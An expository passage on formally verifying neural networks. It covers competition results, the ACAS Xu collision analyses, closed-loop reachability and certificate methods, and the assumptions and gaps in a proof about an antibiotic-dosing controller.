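In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 exactly when the example condition fails, so one neuron can check each condition. Additional neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could check every network quickly could then also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

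The result concerns the worst case as networks grow. It does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify, or that typical trained networks resemble the hard cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 100 competition networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

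The best-known practical example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

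With 300 neurons there are 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 10^90. Early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The counterexamples are also useful results, since each gives a concrete situation in which a network breaks a rule that someone wrote down. (Whether following the advisories keeps two aircraft apart is a separate question about the closed loop.)

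Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. One set of competition problems comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but leaves more neurons undecided. In 2025 the best tool solved 78% of these problems and the next best 35%. A manufacturer choosing among networks that behave alike could therefore pick one that is easy to verify.

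### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The competition is the best available evidence of what verifiers can do. In 2025 the organisers ran seven tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 16 sets of problems, and each problem had its own time limit, such as 20 seconds for a small text classifier and 100 seconds for many image networks. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. Several organisers also develop tools that were entered, but the scoring was automatic and they published the result files.

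| Tool | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict check | The same, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |
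| NNV | 1,101 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |

The first three columns of figures use the strict check. The problem sets contain 2,699 problems in total, and α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of them. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools have converged on the same design, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU.

The columns of wrong answers depend on how the organisers settle disagreements between tools, because they usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to see whether it breaks the specification. Some counterexamples narrowly failed this check because the hardware was different, so the organisers scored everything twice, accepting misses of up to one part in a million the second time.

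The strict figures appear to include some false proofs. The SoundnessBench problem set consists of 50 properties that its designers made false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. The strict check credited NeuralSAT with 12 proofs on this set and CORA with 18, while the tolerant check counted all 30 as wrong. However, the tolerant check can also penalise a correct proof of a property that holds by less than a millionth.

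SobolBox has by far the most errors because it samples many points, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the text classifier, SobolBox received credit under the strict check for 795 proofs out of 1,080 properties, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 647 of them. NNV's 19 errors were all on one set of image problems and may come from its optional statistical mode, which uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

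A tool with no recorded errors may still have bugs, because a false proof comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample or the designers knew the answer beforehand. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. For a medical device, this would matter more than a few extra points, since regulators would need to trust only the checker.

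*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won again, PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the stated box. If the output misses the specification by up to one part in 10,000, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

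Vibecheck, a newcomer, finished second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A verifier written this way may contain code that nobody has read, which makes independently checkable proofs more valuable. SuperSimple finished ninth, ahead of four other tools. It is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting.

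### Pictures and controllers

Reported verifications of networks with millions of weights usually concern local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph, allows every pixel to change slightly and proves that the network's label stays the same. A different photograph needs a new proof. Controller makers usually want a property that holds over the controller's whole input range, or a large and meaningful part of it. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2025 results on both kinds of problem.

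| Problem set | Inputs | Weights | Range covered | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | Whole range | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | Whole range | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Parts of the range | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Near one photograph | 18 of 18 |
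| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Near one photograph | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Near one photograph | 125 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights, but most are zero, and with only two inputs a verifier can divide the whole input range into small pieces. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, because they have thousands of inputs and contain operations more complicated than ReLU. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the designers of the last two sets removed the easy problems beforehand.

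The regions around each photograph can be tiny. In one set of problems, the proof covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger regions are possible if developers train the network to be easy to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each pixel's brightness. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under such changes for 66.0%. For a similar network trained for changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. About 5% of 60,000 problems on six such networks timed out, even with 1,000 seconds for each problem.

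Properties of small controllers are relatively easy to prove, partly because the networks have few inputs and few neurons. Their inputs are also physical quantities with known limits, such as the range of a glucose sensor, so engineers can specify exactly which input ranges a proof must cover. Unlike "looks like a cat", the rules for a controller are easy to write as inequalities, such as "the dose is below 4 units per hour".

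The miniature AIDANET network, with roughly 2,800 weights, is smaller than an ACAS Xu network, so current tools should be able to prove a dose limit for a network of its size. The main complication is that a controller may also read past glucose values. Two hours of readings at five-minute intervals add up to 24 inputs for glucose alone. Halving the range of every input produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu's five inputs but almost 17 million for 24, so the verifier has to rely on splitting neurons instead. A box that bounds each reading separately also includes impossible histories, such as glucose jumping from 40 to 400 mg/dL and back within ten minutes. A proof over that box is still valid, but the verifier may report a counterexample that could never occur. Engineers can exclude such histories by limiting the change between successive readings.

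Some useful rules compare the network's outputs on two inputs. One is the stress-test rule that raising a single glucose reading must not lower the dose. A verifier can check this rule for every input by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. The competition's standard format had no direct way to express such rules until 2026, when a new version added one and the contest included 50 problems of this kind on ACAS Xu networks.

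The small dosing network fails this check. When glucose is at target and steady, it gives 0.2 units per hour. When glucose is 10 mg/dL higher and still steady, h1 stays at zero, h2 drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the dose falls to 0.12. The network stays below the 4-unit limit everywhere in the box, but in this part of the box it gives less insulin when the patient needs slightly more.

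## Proving the controller and the physical system safe together

A dosing network can respect a limit on every dose and still harm the patient. Suppose a verifier has proved that the insulin dose never exceeds 4 units per hour. A network that gives 3 units per hour for eight hours obeys the limit, yet it delivers 24 units to someone who is asleep and not eating. Whether the network would keep giving 3 units depends on how the patient's glucose responds to the early doses. Rules for a closed loop therefore usually concern the state of the physical system rather than the network's output, as *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) explains. Proving such a rule requires a model of the physical system, here the patient, as well as the network.

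### Collisions in the ACAS Xu closed loop

A proof about the network alone can miss collisions that depend on how the aircraft move. An ACAS Xu network can correctly order a turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") approaches from straight ahead, but the two aircraft may still collide because the turn is too slow or because an advisory a few seconds later reverses it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft they control together. The networks compress a rule table from an early prototype of ACAS Xu to about a thousandth of its size, so the results do not apply to later versions. Bak and Tran made the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft came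 within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could run the networks on each one. They divided all possible collisions into 1.27 million small sets and worked backwards from each, second by second, to find the states that could have led to it. If they reached a state where the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, outside the system's range, they replayed that encounter on the original networks without rounding.

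This usually produced a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path and would not have collided with it, but the system turned the aircraft back into the path.

Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters, each batch the same size as an earlier evaluation of the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

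Bak and Tran did prove, in 32 minutes of computation, that the system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. It also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second could pass through the danger zone between checks, since they cross it in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods can extend the analysis to cover the time between checks.

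### Following every possible state forwards

Most tools for closed loops work forwards from the starting states. They enclose the reachable set, meaning all the states that the plant can get into, by repeating the same steps:

1. Enclose the current states in a set.
2. Compute bounds on the controller's output over that set, using the methods of a network verifier.
3. Advance the plant model to the next controller update, and enclose every state it can pass through on the way.
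4. Use the resulting set as the new starting point.

If no enclosure touches an unsafe state before the chosen end time, the system is safe for that period. The method is sound because the enclosures together contain every state the system can reach in that time. They may also contain states it cannot reach, so if one touches an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive.

The difficulty is that the excess can grow with every step. Take a plant whose next state is x' = x + u, with the controller u = −0.5x and x starting anywhere between 1 and 2. The controller halves x at each step. A tool that handles x and u as separate ranges gets a very different answer:

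| Step | True range of x | Width | Range if the tool ignores the link | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 to 1.5 | 2.25 |

In the first step, u lies between −1 and −0.5. The tool gets its upper limit of 1.5 for the next x by adding u = −0.5 to x = 2, although the controller outputs −0.5 only when x is 1. After ten steps, the tool's range for x is about 58 wide, compared with a true width of about 0.001, and the tool can't prove that x stays positive.

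Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces delays the problem. To keep each piece's enclosure narrower than 0.1 after ten steps, the tool would need 577 pieces. That is easy with one state variable, but six variables split equally finely would require about 4 × 10^16 pieces.

A better solution is to keep the link between x and u. A zonotope does this by writing every variable in terms of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here, one unknown e is enough:

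x = 1.5 + 0.5e

u = −0.5x = −0.75 − 0.25e

x' = x + u = 0.75 + 0.25e

The last line gives exactly 0.5 to 1, because the e in u partly cancels the e in x. A ReLU does not fit this form when its input z can be positive or negative, so the tool replaces it with a straight line plus an error. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, the replacement is 0.5z + 0.125 + 0.125e2, where e2 is a new unknown. A network adds many such unknowns at every update, and tools eventually merge some to save time, which enlarges the enclosure again.

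Zonotopes also lose precision when the plant's equations are nonlinear. If x = 1.5 + 0.5e, then x² = 2.25 + 1.5e + 0.25e². A zonotope allows only linear terms, so it encloses the e² term using another unknown and gives a range of 0.75 to 4 instead of 1 to 4. A Taylor model keeps a polynomial in the unknowns, up to a chosen power, and adds a small interval to cover the rest. It represents this example exactly if squares are allowed. Higher powers give tighter enclosures but take longer to compute.

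### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability covers a fixed period, but a patient may wear a pump for years. A proof for unlimited time usually relies on an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. In the example above, the range from 0 to 2 is an invariant because halving any number in that range gives a number still in the range. Checking one step therefore proves that x never becomes negative, however long the system runs.

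A barrier function describes an invariant with a formula. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the controller is in charge. A function B is a barrier if

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(g(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The system starts where B is zero or less, and the last condition keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. If the states above 3 or below −3 are unsafe in the example, B(x) = |x| − 2 meets all three conditions.

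A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a target state x*. It is a continuous function V with

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*

For the halving example, V(x) = x² works as a Lyapunov function because each step divides it by four. In insulin dosing, a Lyapunov function could show that glucose returns to target after a meal, but glucose might still fall dangerously low on the way. A barrier function could rule that out without showing that glucose ever returns to target.

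Network verifiers can check these conditions. Li and colleagues give α,β-CROWN the controller, the plant model and V as one formula, and it bounds V(g(x)) − V(x) over a box of states, splitting the box where necessary. At x* the difference is zero, so no verifier can prove it is negative there. Li and colleagues allow a small positive tolerance (a millionth in their example code), so the check cannot establish that the system settles exactly at x*. The proof applies only if the system stays inside the box.

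Finding a suitable function is often harder than checking it, so researchers train a second network to serve as one. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, did this for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. Their certificate combines both kinds of function. It uses constants α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0, and must satisfy

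V(x) ≥ γ for every state

V(x) ≤ β for every starting state

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state

V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β

V starts at β or lower and falls by at least ε at each step, so it never climbs to α, the level at which unsafe states begin. It also can't fall below γ, so the spacecraft must reach the goal within (β − γ)/ε steps. With β = 10, γ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 100 steps.

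Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together on sampled states, with a penalty for each violated condition. They then used the verifier Marabou to search for violations among all the states in question, added any counterexamples to the training data, and trained again until Marabou found none. The guarantee comes entirely from the last check, so it doesn't rely on the training being correct. The method produced a controller that provably docks and keeps to the speed limit, whereas several reachability methods failed on the same problem.

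Another method, k-induction, helps when a rule is true but a single step is not enough to prove it. The rule must hold for the first k steps from every starting state, and any k consecutive states that satisfy it must always lead to another that does. Looking further ahead can help with insulin dosing because glucose may keep rising for a while after a dose. The rule "high glucose is lower at the next reading" is therefore false, but a similar rule that looks several readings ahead may be true.

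Mandal and colleagues adapted k-induction to show that the spacecraft makes progress. They proved that from any state in a specified region, either the spacecraft's distance from the target or its speed falls by at least a fixed amount within k steps. Speed cannot fall below zero, so the distance must eventually fall. The proof needed 71 subregions and values of k up to 12. It shows that the spacecraft starts to approach the target, but not that it arrives.

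Their original controller, with 256 neurons in each of two layers, had failed this test. In one counterexample it moved steadily away from the target for many steps before turning round. They changed the reward, reduced each layer to 20 neurons and trained from starting points within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. The new controller flew more directly and was easier to verify, though starting closer to the target also made its training task easier.

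### Reusing a proof from control theory

Control engineers have proved many simple control rules safe for unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such a proof to a neural network. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state, and a proof that any controller that stays within that range is safe. Engineers write the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical systems, and a computer checks it.

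Cruise control is their introductory example. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the speed at which the gap is closing, B the strongest braking available and T the longest time between decisions. The car can still avoid a collision if v²/(2B) < p. An acceleration a is therefore acceptable if the car could still brake in time after T seconds of it. As long as the gap is still closing at that point, this means

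(v + aT)²/(2B) < p − vT − aT²/2

Suppose the gap is 25 metres and closing at 10 m/s, the strongest braking is 5 m/s², and the controller decides once a second. Accelerating at 1 m/s² leaves a gap of 14.5 metres, and the car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the envelope permits it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves 14 metres, but the car needs 14.4, so the envelope forbids it.

The remaining step is to show that the network chooses a permitted acceleration in every state from which braking would still work. Each choice involves only one run of the network, so a network verifier can check this without analysing the car's motion again. If the check succeeds, the unlimited-time guarantee applies to the network too.

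The condition contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic, which replaces the nonlinear terms with linear approximations, passes the simplified problems to an ordinary verifier and checks any counterexample against the exact formula. Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a relative of ACAS Xu that issues climb and descend advisories to pilots. It has a separate network for each previous advisory, and the largest networks they verified had 270 neurons. For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks were safe for unlimited time and six were not. In one counterexample, the system issued a climb advisory and then reversed it to a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The analysis left out "clear of conflict" advisories, and even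 the two safe networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average in trials but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

VerSAILLE requires that someone has already proved an envelope for the plant. In the cruise-control example, full braking is always permitted. Insulin dosing has no equivalent, because a pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered. An envelope for dosing would have to forbid some doses based on how much insulin is still active, well before glucose is low.

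### The 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH, a workshop on verifying physical systems, runs an annual competition that includes closed-loop tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by keeping squares and products of the unknowns. JuliaReach combines Taylor models of the plant with zonotopes for the network, and CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the linear bounds used in α,β-CROWN. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and flat-sided regions. The developers ran their own tools on the same server, and the competition does not rank the tools.

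In the table, "falsified" means a tool found a run that breaks the specification. CORA and JuliaReach confirm such a run by computing bounds guaranteed to contain it, since an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors. "Unknown" means a tool could neither prove nor disprove the specification. The published results have no separate category for timeouts.

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time covered (controller updates) | Result |
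|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s (50) | Verified by all four |
| Cart with a rotating arm, three controllers | 4 | 3 layers, of 20 in two controllers | 5 or 20 s (10 or 20) | All verified |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s (50) | Verified by three |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus last advisory | 9 networks, 5 layers of 20 | 10 s (10) | Some starting conditions verified, others falsified |
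| Single pendulum | 2 | Not given | 1 s (20) | Verified by three, falsified by immrax |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | Not given | 0.4 or 1 s (20) | One verified by two tools, the other falsified |
| Airplane | 12 | Not given | 2 s (20) | Falsified |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s (30) | Verified by three |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s (50) | Verified by two |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s (40) | Unknown |
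| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s (30) | Both verified |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Not given | 10 s (500) | Verified by CORA, for a reduced starting set |

A benchmark with few state variables can be harder to verify than one with many. Two tools verified the 12-variable quadrotor, CORA in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in almost an hour. No tool solved spacecraft docking, which has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its curved speed limit. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable while its enclosure grew out of control, much like the one in the halving example.

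The pole on a cart is hard for a different reason. Its controller updates 50 times a second, so errors can accumulate over 500 updates. CORA succeeded only when each variable's starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

Some of the verified results are narrower than they appear in the table. The vertical collision benchmark lets the pilot choose among accelerations after most advisories, but the tools fixed that choice in advance, always taking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. They verified two of four starting climb rates with the middle choice and only one with the worst choice.

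Small differences in timing can also change whether a system meets its specification. The single pendulum violates its specification in immrax, which treats the controller as acting continuously, but three other tools proved that it meets the specification when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. A proof for a real device therefore has to model the software's timing exactly. For attitude control, the results table lists immrax's result as falsified, but the text describes a successful proof.

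As in the docking study, training strongly affects how easy a controller is to verify. For robot navigation, the organisers compared a controller trained in the ordinary way with one trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### The distance to a patient or a distillation column

Network size is unlikely to be the main obstacle for insulin, because the miniature AIDANET network is smaller than several of the networks in the table. The physical system and the length of time a proof must cover pose harder problems.

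Apart from the pole on a cart, no benchmark covers more than 50 controller updates. With a dose every five minutes, 50 updates last just over four hours, while a full day needs 288. Most benchmarks also cover only a small range of starting states. In the cruise-control benchmark, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. A useful proof for insulin dosing would have to cover a wide range of starting glucose levels and any plausible starting amount of active insulin.

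The benchmarks also assume the plant's equations and constants are known. Only the unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance, of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. A real patient is less predictable, because meal sizes are unknown and the response to insulin varies between people and from day to day. None of the benchmark descriptions includes sensor error, which every glucose sensor has. If the controller also reads past glucose values, those readings become part of the state the tool must follow.

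Scale is a problem when verifying a chemical plant. A standard model of a distillation column has at least one variable for each tray (the levels inside the column where liquid and vapour meet), so a 40-tray column needs at least 40 variables, more than three times as many as any benchmark. The Yokkaichi controller is also apparently not a neural network, so these tools would need changes to analyse it.

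An invariant would avoid the need to reason over a long time horizon, because it requires a proof of only one step. But it would have to hold under every disturbance the proof allows, and for some disturbances no such invariant exists. If a patient can exercise hard at any moment with plenty of insulin already active, glucose may fall too low even if the pump stops immediately. Engineers therefore have to decide which meals, exercise and changes in insulin response to exclude, and the proof does not cover a patient who experiences any of them.

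## A proof for an antibiotic-dosing controller and what it assumes

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) proved in *Vancomycert* that a network dosing the antibiotic vancomycin never pushes the drug's concentration in the blood above a chosen limit, however many doses it gives. Vancomycin treats severe bacterial infections, but too much can damage the kidneys and too little can leave the infection uncured. Sirman and colleagues cite a hospital study in which 31.7% of patients on the drug suffered kidney damage from it.

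### One dose, then every dose

The proof uses the simplest standard model of a drug in the body. The model treats the body as one container of volume V. A swallowed dose enters the blood at a rate set by ka, the absorption constant, and the body clears it at a rate set by ke, the elimination constant. After t hours, a dose of D milligrams has produced the concentration

C(D, t) = D × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t))

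The concentration rises, peaks at t = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke), and then falls. For several doses, the model adds the curves for each dose.

The network chooses a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: current drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Sirman and colleagues trained it to imitate a hand-written dosing rule on 50 simulated patients, each followed for 24 days. That gives about 2,400 dosing decisions to train about 9,000 weights.

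The safety argument rests on one condition. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose, then

c + (peak concentration that the dose adds) ≤ limit

For a given patient, the peak is a fixed number times the dose, so the condition is linear and the network verifier Marabou can check it. The check covers every concentration from zero to the limit, temperatures from 36.5 to 40°C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg.

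Sirman and colleagues prove that the concentration stays strictly below the limit. Proving "at most the limit" would require Marabou to search for a concentration strictly above it, and Marabou does not support strict inequalities in a search. When the patient is already at the limit, no positive dose can keep the concentration strictly below it, so they treat the top 1% of the range separately. In that part of the range, the dose must stay under a tiny threshold, and they count any dose under the threshold as zero.

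An induction proof extends the result from one dose to any number. It is written in Rocq, a proof assistant, or program that checks every step of a proof people have written. The induction assumes that the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the time the next dose is due. The interval between doses is long enough for every earlier dose to have passed its peak, so the drug already in the blood can only decrease. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The condition ensures that the total stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies again, so being within the limit at each dosing time is an invariant.

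A single specification, written in the Vehicle language, produces both Marabou's task and the corresponding assumption in Rocq. This makes it less likely that the two programs use different versions of the condition.

### A worked dose

The paper leaves the constants as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let ka be 1.0 per hour, ke 0.1 per hour, V 50 litres and the limit 20 mg/L. A dose peaks after ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.6 hours, when each milligram has added 0.015485 mg/L. For a patient at 12 mg/L, the condition is

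12 + 0.015485 × D ≤ 20

so the largest permitted dose is about 517 mg.

The condition is cautious because it includes all of the original 12 mg/L, although the body clears some of it while the new dose is being absorbed. In the model, the concentration actually peaks at 17.7 mg/L. The table shows what happens if the patient receives 517 mg but one of the assumptions is wrong.

| What differs from the assumptions | Level according to the condition (mg/L) | Actual peak in the model (mg/L) |
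|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| Elimination is 0.05 per hour | 20.8 | 19.3 |
| Elimination is 0.02 per hour | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| The sensor reads 12 but the true level is 16 | 24.0 | 21.1 |
| The dose goes into a vein over one hour | 21.8 | 20.7 |

At half the assumed elimination rate, the condition fails, but this patient still stays below the limit. At a fifth of the assumed rate, the patient exceeds it. Elimination depends on the kidneys, which vancomycin can damage, so the drug can change a rate that the proof treats as constant.

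A developer can make the condition robust by accepting smaller doses. A dose adds at most D/V, the concentration it would produce if all of it entered the blood at once and none had yet left. Requiring c + D/V ≤ 20 therefore covers every absorption and elimination rate, as well as delivery into a vein, provided that earlier doses have stopped raising the level. This lowers the largest allowed dose from 517 mg to 400 mg. The limit falls to 200 mg if the reading may be 4 mg/L too low, and to 140 mg if V might also be only 35 litres.

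### Where the theorem and the patient differ

The model assumes that patients swallow the drug. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors give it intravenously for infections outside the gut. The trial report *MIPD of vancomycin in adults* (2026) lists infections of the blood, heart, bone and skin among its main uses, and IVTEAM's *Vancomycin concentration-time curves in ICU patients* (2026) describes 401 intensive-care patients who received it intravenously. Sirman and colleagues present their method as suitable for any oral drug, which is a fairer description of what they proved. They acknowledge that models with several compartments describe vancomycin more accurately.

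The check requires values for V, ka and ke before it starts, so a patient with different constants needs a new check. In the training simulator, V varied with age and weight, but the proof uses a single value because a V that changed with the network's inputs would make the condition nonlinear.

A patient's readings can also fall outside the range that Marabou checked. A healthy white cell count is roughly 4,000 to 11,000 per microlitre, so the count of a patient who is recovering well may drop below the lower bound of 7,500. This problem did not appear in simulation because the simulator kept temperature and white cell count within preset bounds. A simple remedy would be to replace any reading outside the checked range with the nearest value inside it before running the network.

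Because of another gap in the definitions, the theorem as written does not describe a patient who starts with drug in the blood. The condition on the first dose includes that drug, but the theorem's running total adds up only the doses that the network gives. Suppose the patient in the example starts at 12 mg/L and receives 517 mg. Twelve hours later, the true level in the model is 7.1 mg/L, but the theorem's total is 3.5 mg/L, and in the theorem the network chooses the second dose from the lower figure. The gap looks repairable if the starting drug is already declining, since adding it to the total leaves the induction intact. If the patient swallowed a dose shortly beforehand, the level may still be rising, in which case the argument fails.

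Finally, Rocq takes Marabou's answer as an axiom, which means it accepts the answer without checking it. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou, or in the translation between the programs, could invalidate the result. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a separate checker for Marabou's proofs that could help reduce this risk. It relies on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then by this lemma one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Checking those numbers takes only arithmetic, even when finding them takes a long time.

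### Earlier work on insulin

Earlier verification of insulin systems proved less about the patient. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) checked a network that only predicts glucose; a separate algorithm chooses the dose. The network takes 36 numbers covering an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data, and predicts glucose over the next half-hour. They trained it on simulated patients. Its typical error on test data was 3 mg/dL, within the 12 mg/dL they would accept.

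They then turned basic physiology into rules for a verifier, including that insulin lowers glucose and that glucose changes by at most 40 mg/dL in five minutes. The network broke every rule. Bagheri and colleagues concluded that high accuracy does not show that a network has learned how the body works. The data may partly explain the result. Glucose was in the normal range in 99.75% of the samples, so the average error is a poor measure of accuracy at high or low glucose.

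Some rules held after the team narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. Even then, some held for a network with eight neurons in each hidden layer but failed for a larger one, and others held only for the larger one. The larger network had layers of 128 and 64 neurons, like the vancomycin network. Marabou took 16 days to prove one rule about it, and that rule covered only glucose readings between 109 and 180 mg/dL.

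Bagheri and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that verified a learned component of an insulin system, and it compared the outputs of two identical networks given slightly different inputs. Neither that study nor theirs proved anything about the closed loop. The vancomycin proof applies to the closed loop, but it only has to track the drug itself, which is easier than predicting glucose.

### When the requirement is wrong

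A bad controller can look safe if the proof covers the wrong requirement. The vancomycin specification sets an upper limit on the drug but no minimum, so a network that gave a thousandth of a milligram every 12 hours could pass every check while the infection went untreated. Sirman and colleagues built their network only to show that a trained network can satisfy the condition, so they did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

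Adding a minimum drug level might conflict with the 20 mg/L limit. Doctors often judge vancomycin by its trough, the level just before the next dose. *Development and Validation of a Residual Deep Neural Network*, a study of children, gives the target trough as 10 to 20 µg/mL (the same as mg/L). With the constants in the worked example, a controller that always gave the largest permitted dose would settle at a trough of about 7.6 mg/L. On 12-hourly doses, this patient therefore can't reach the target trough if the level must stay within 20 mg/L at every moment.

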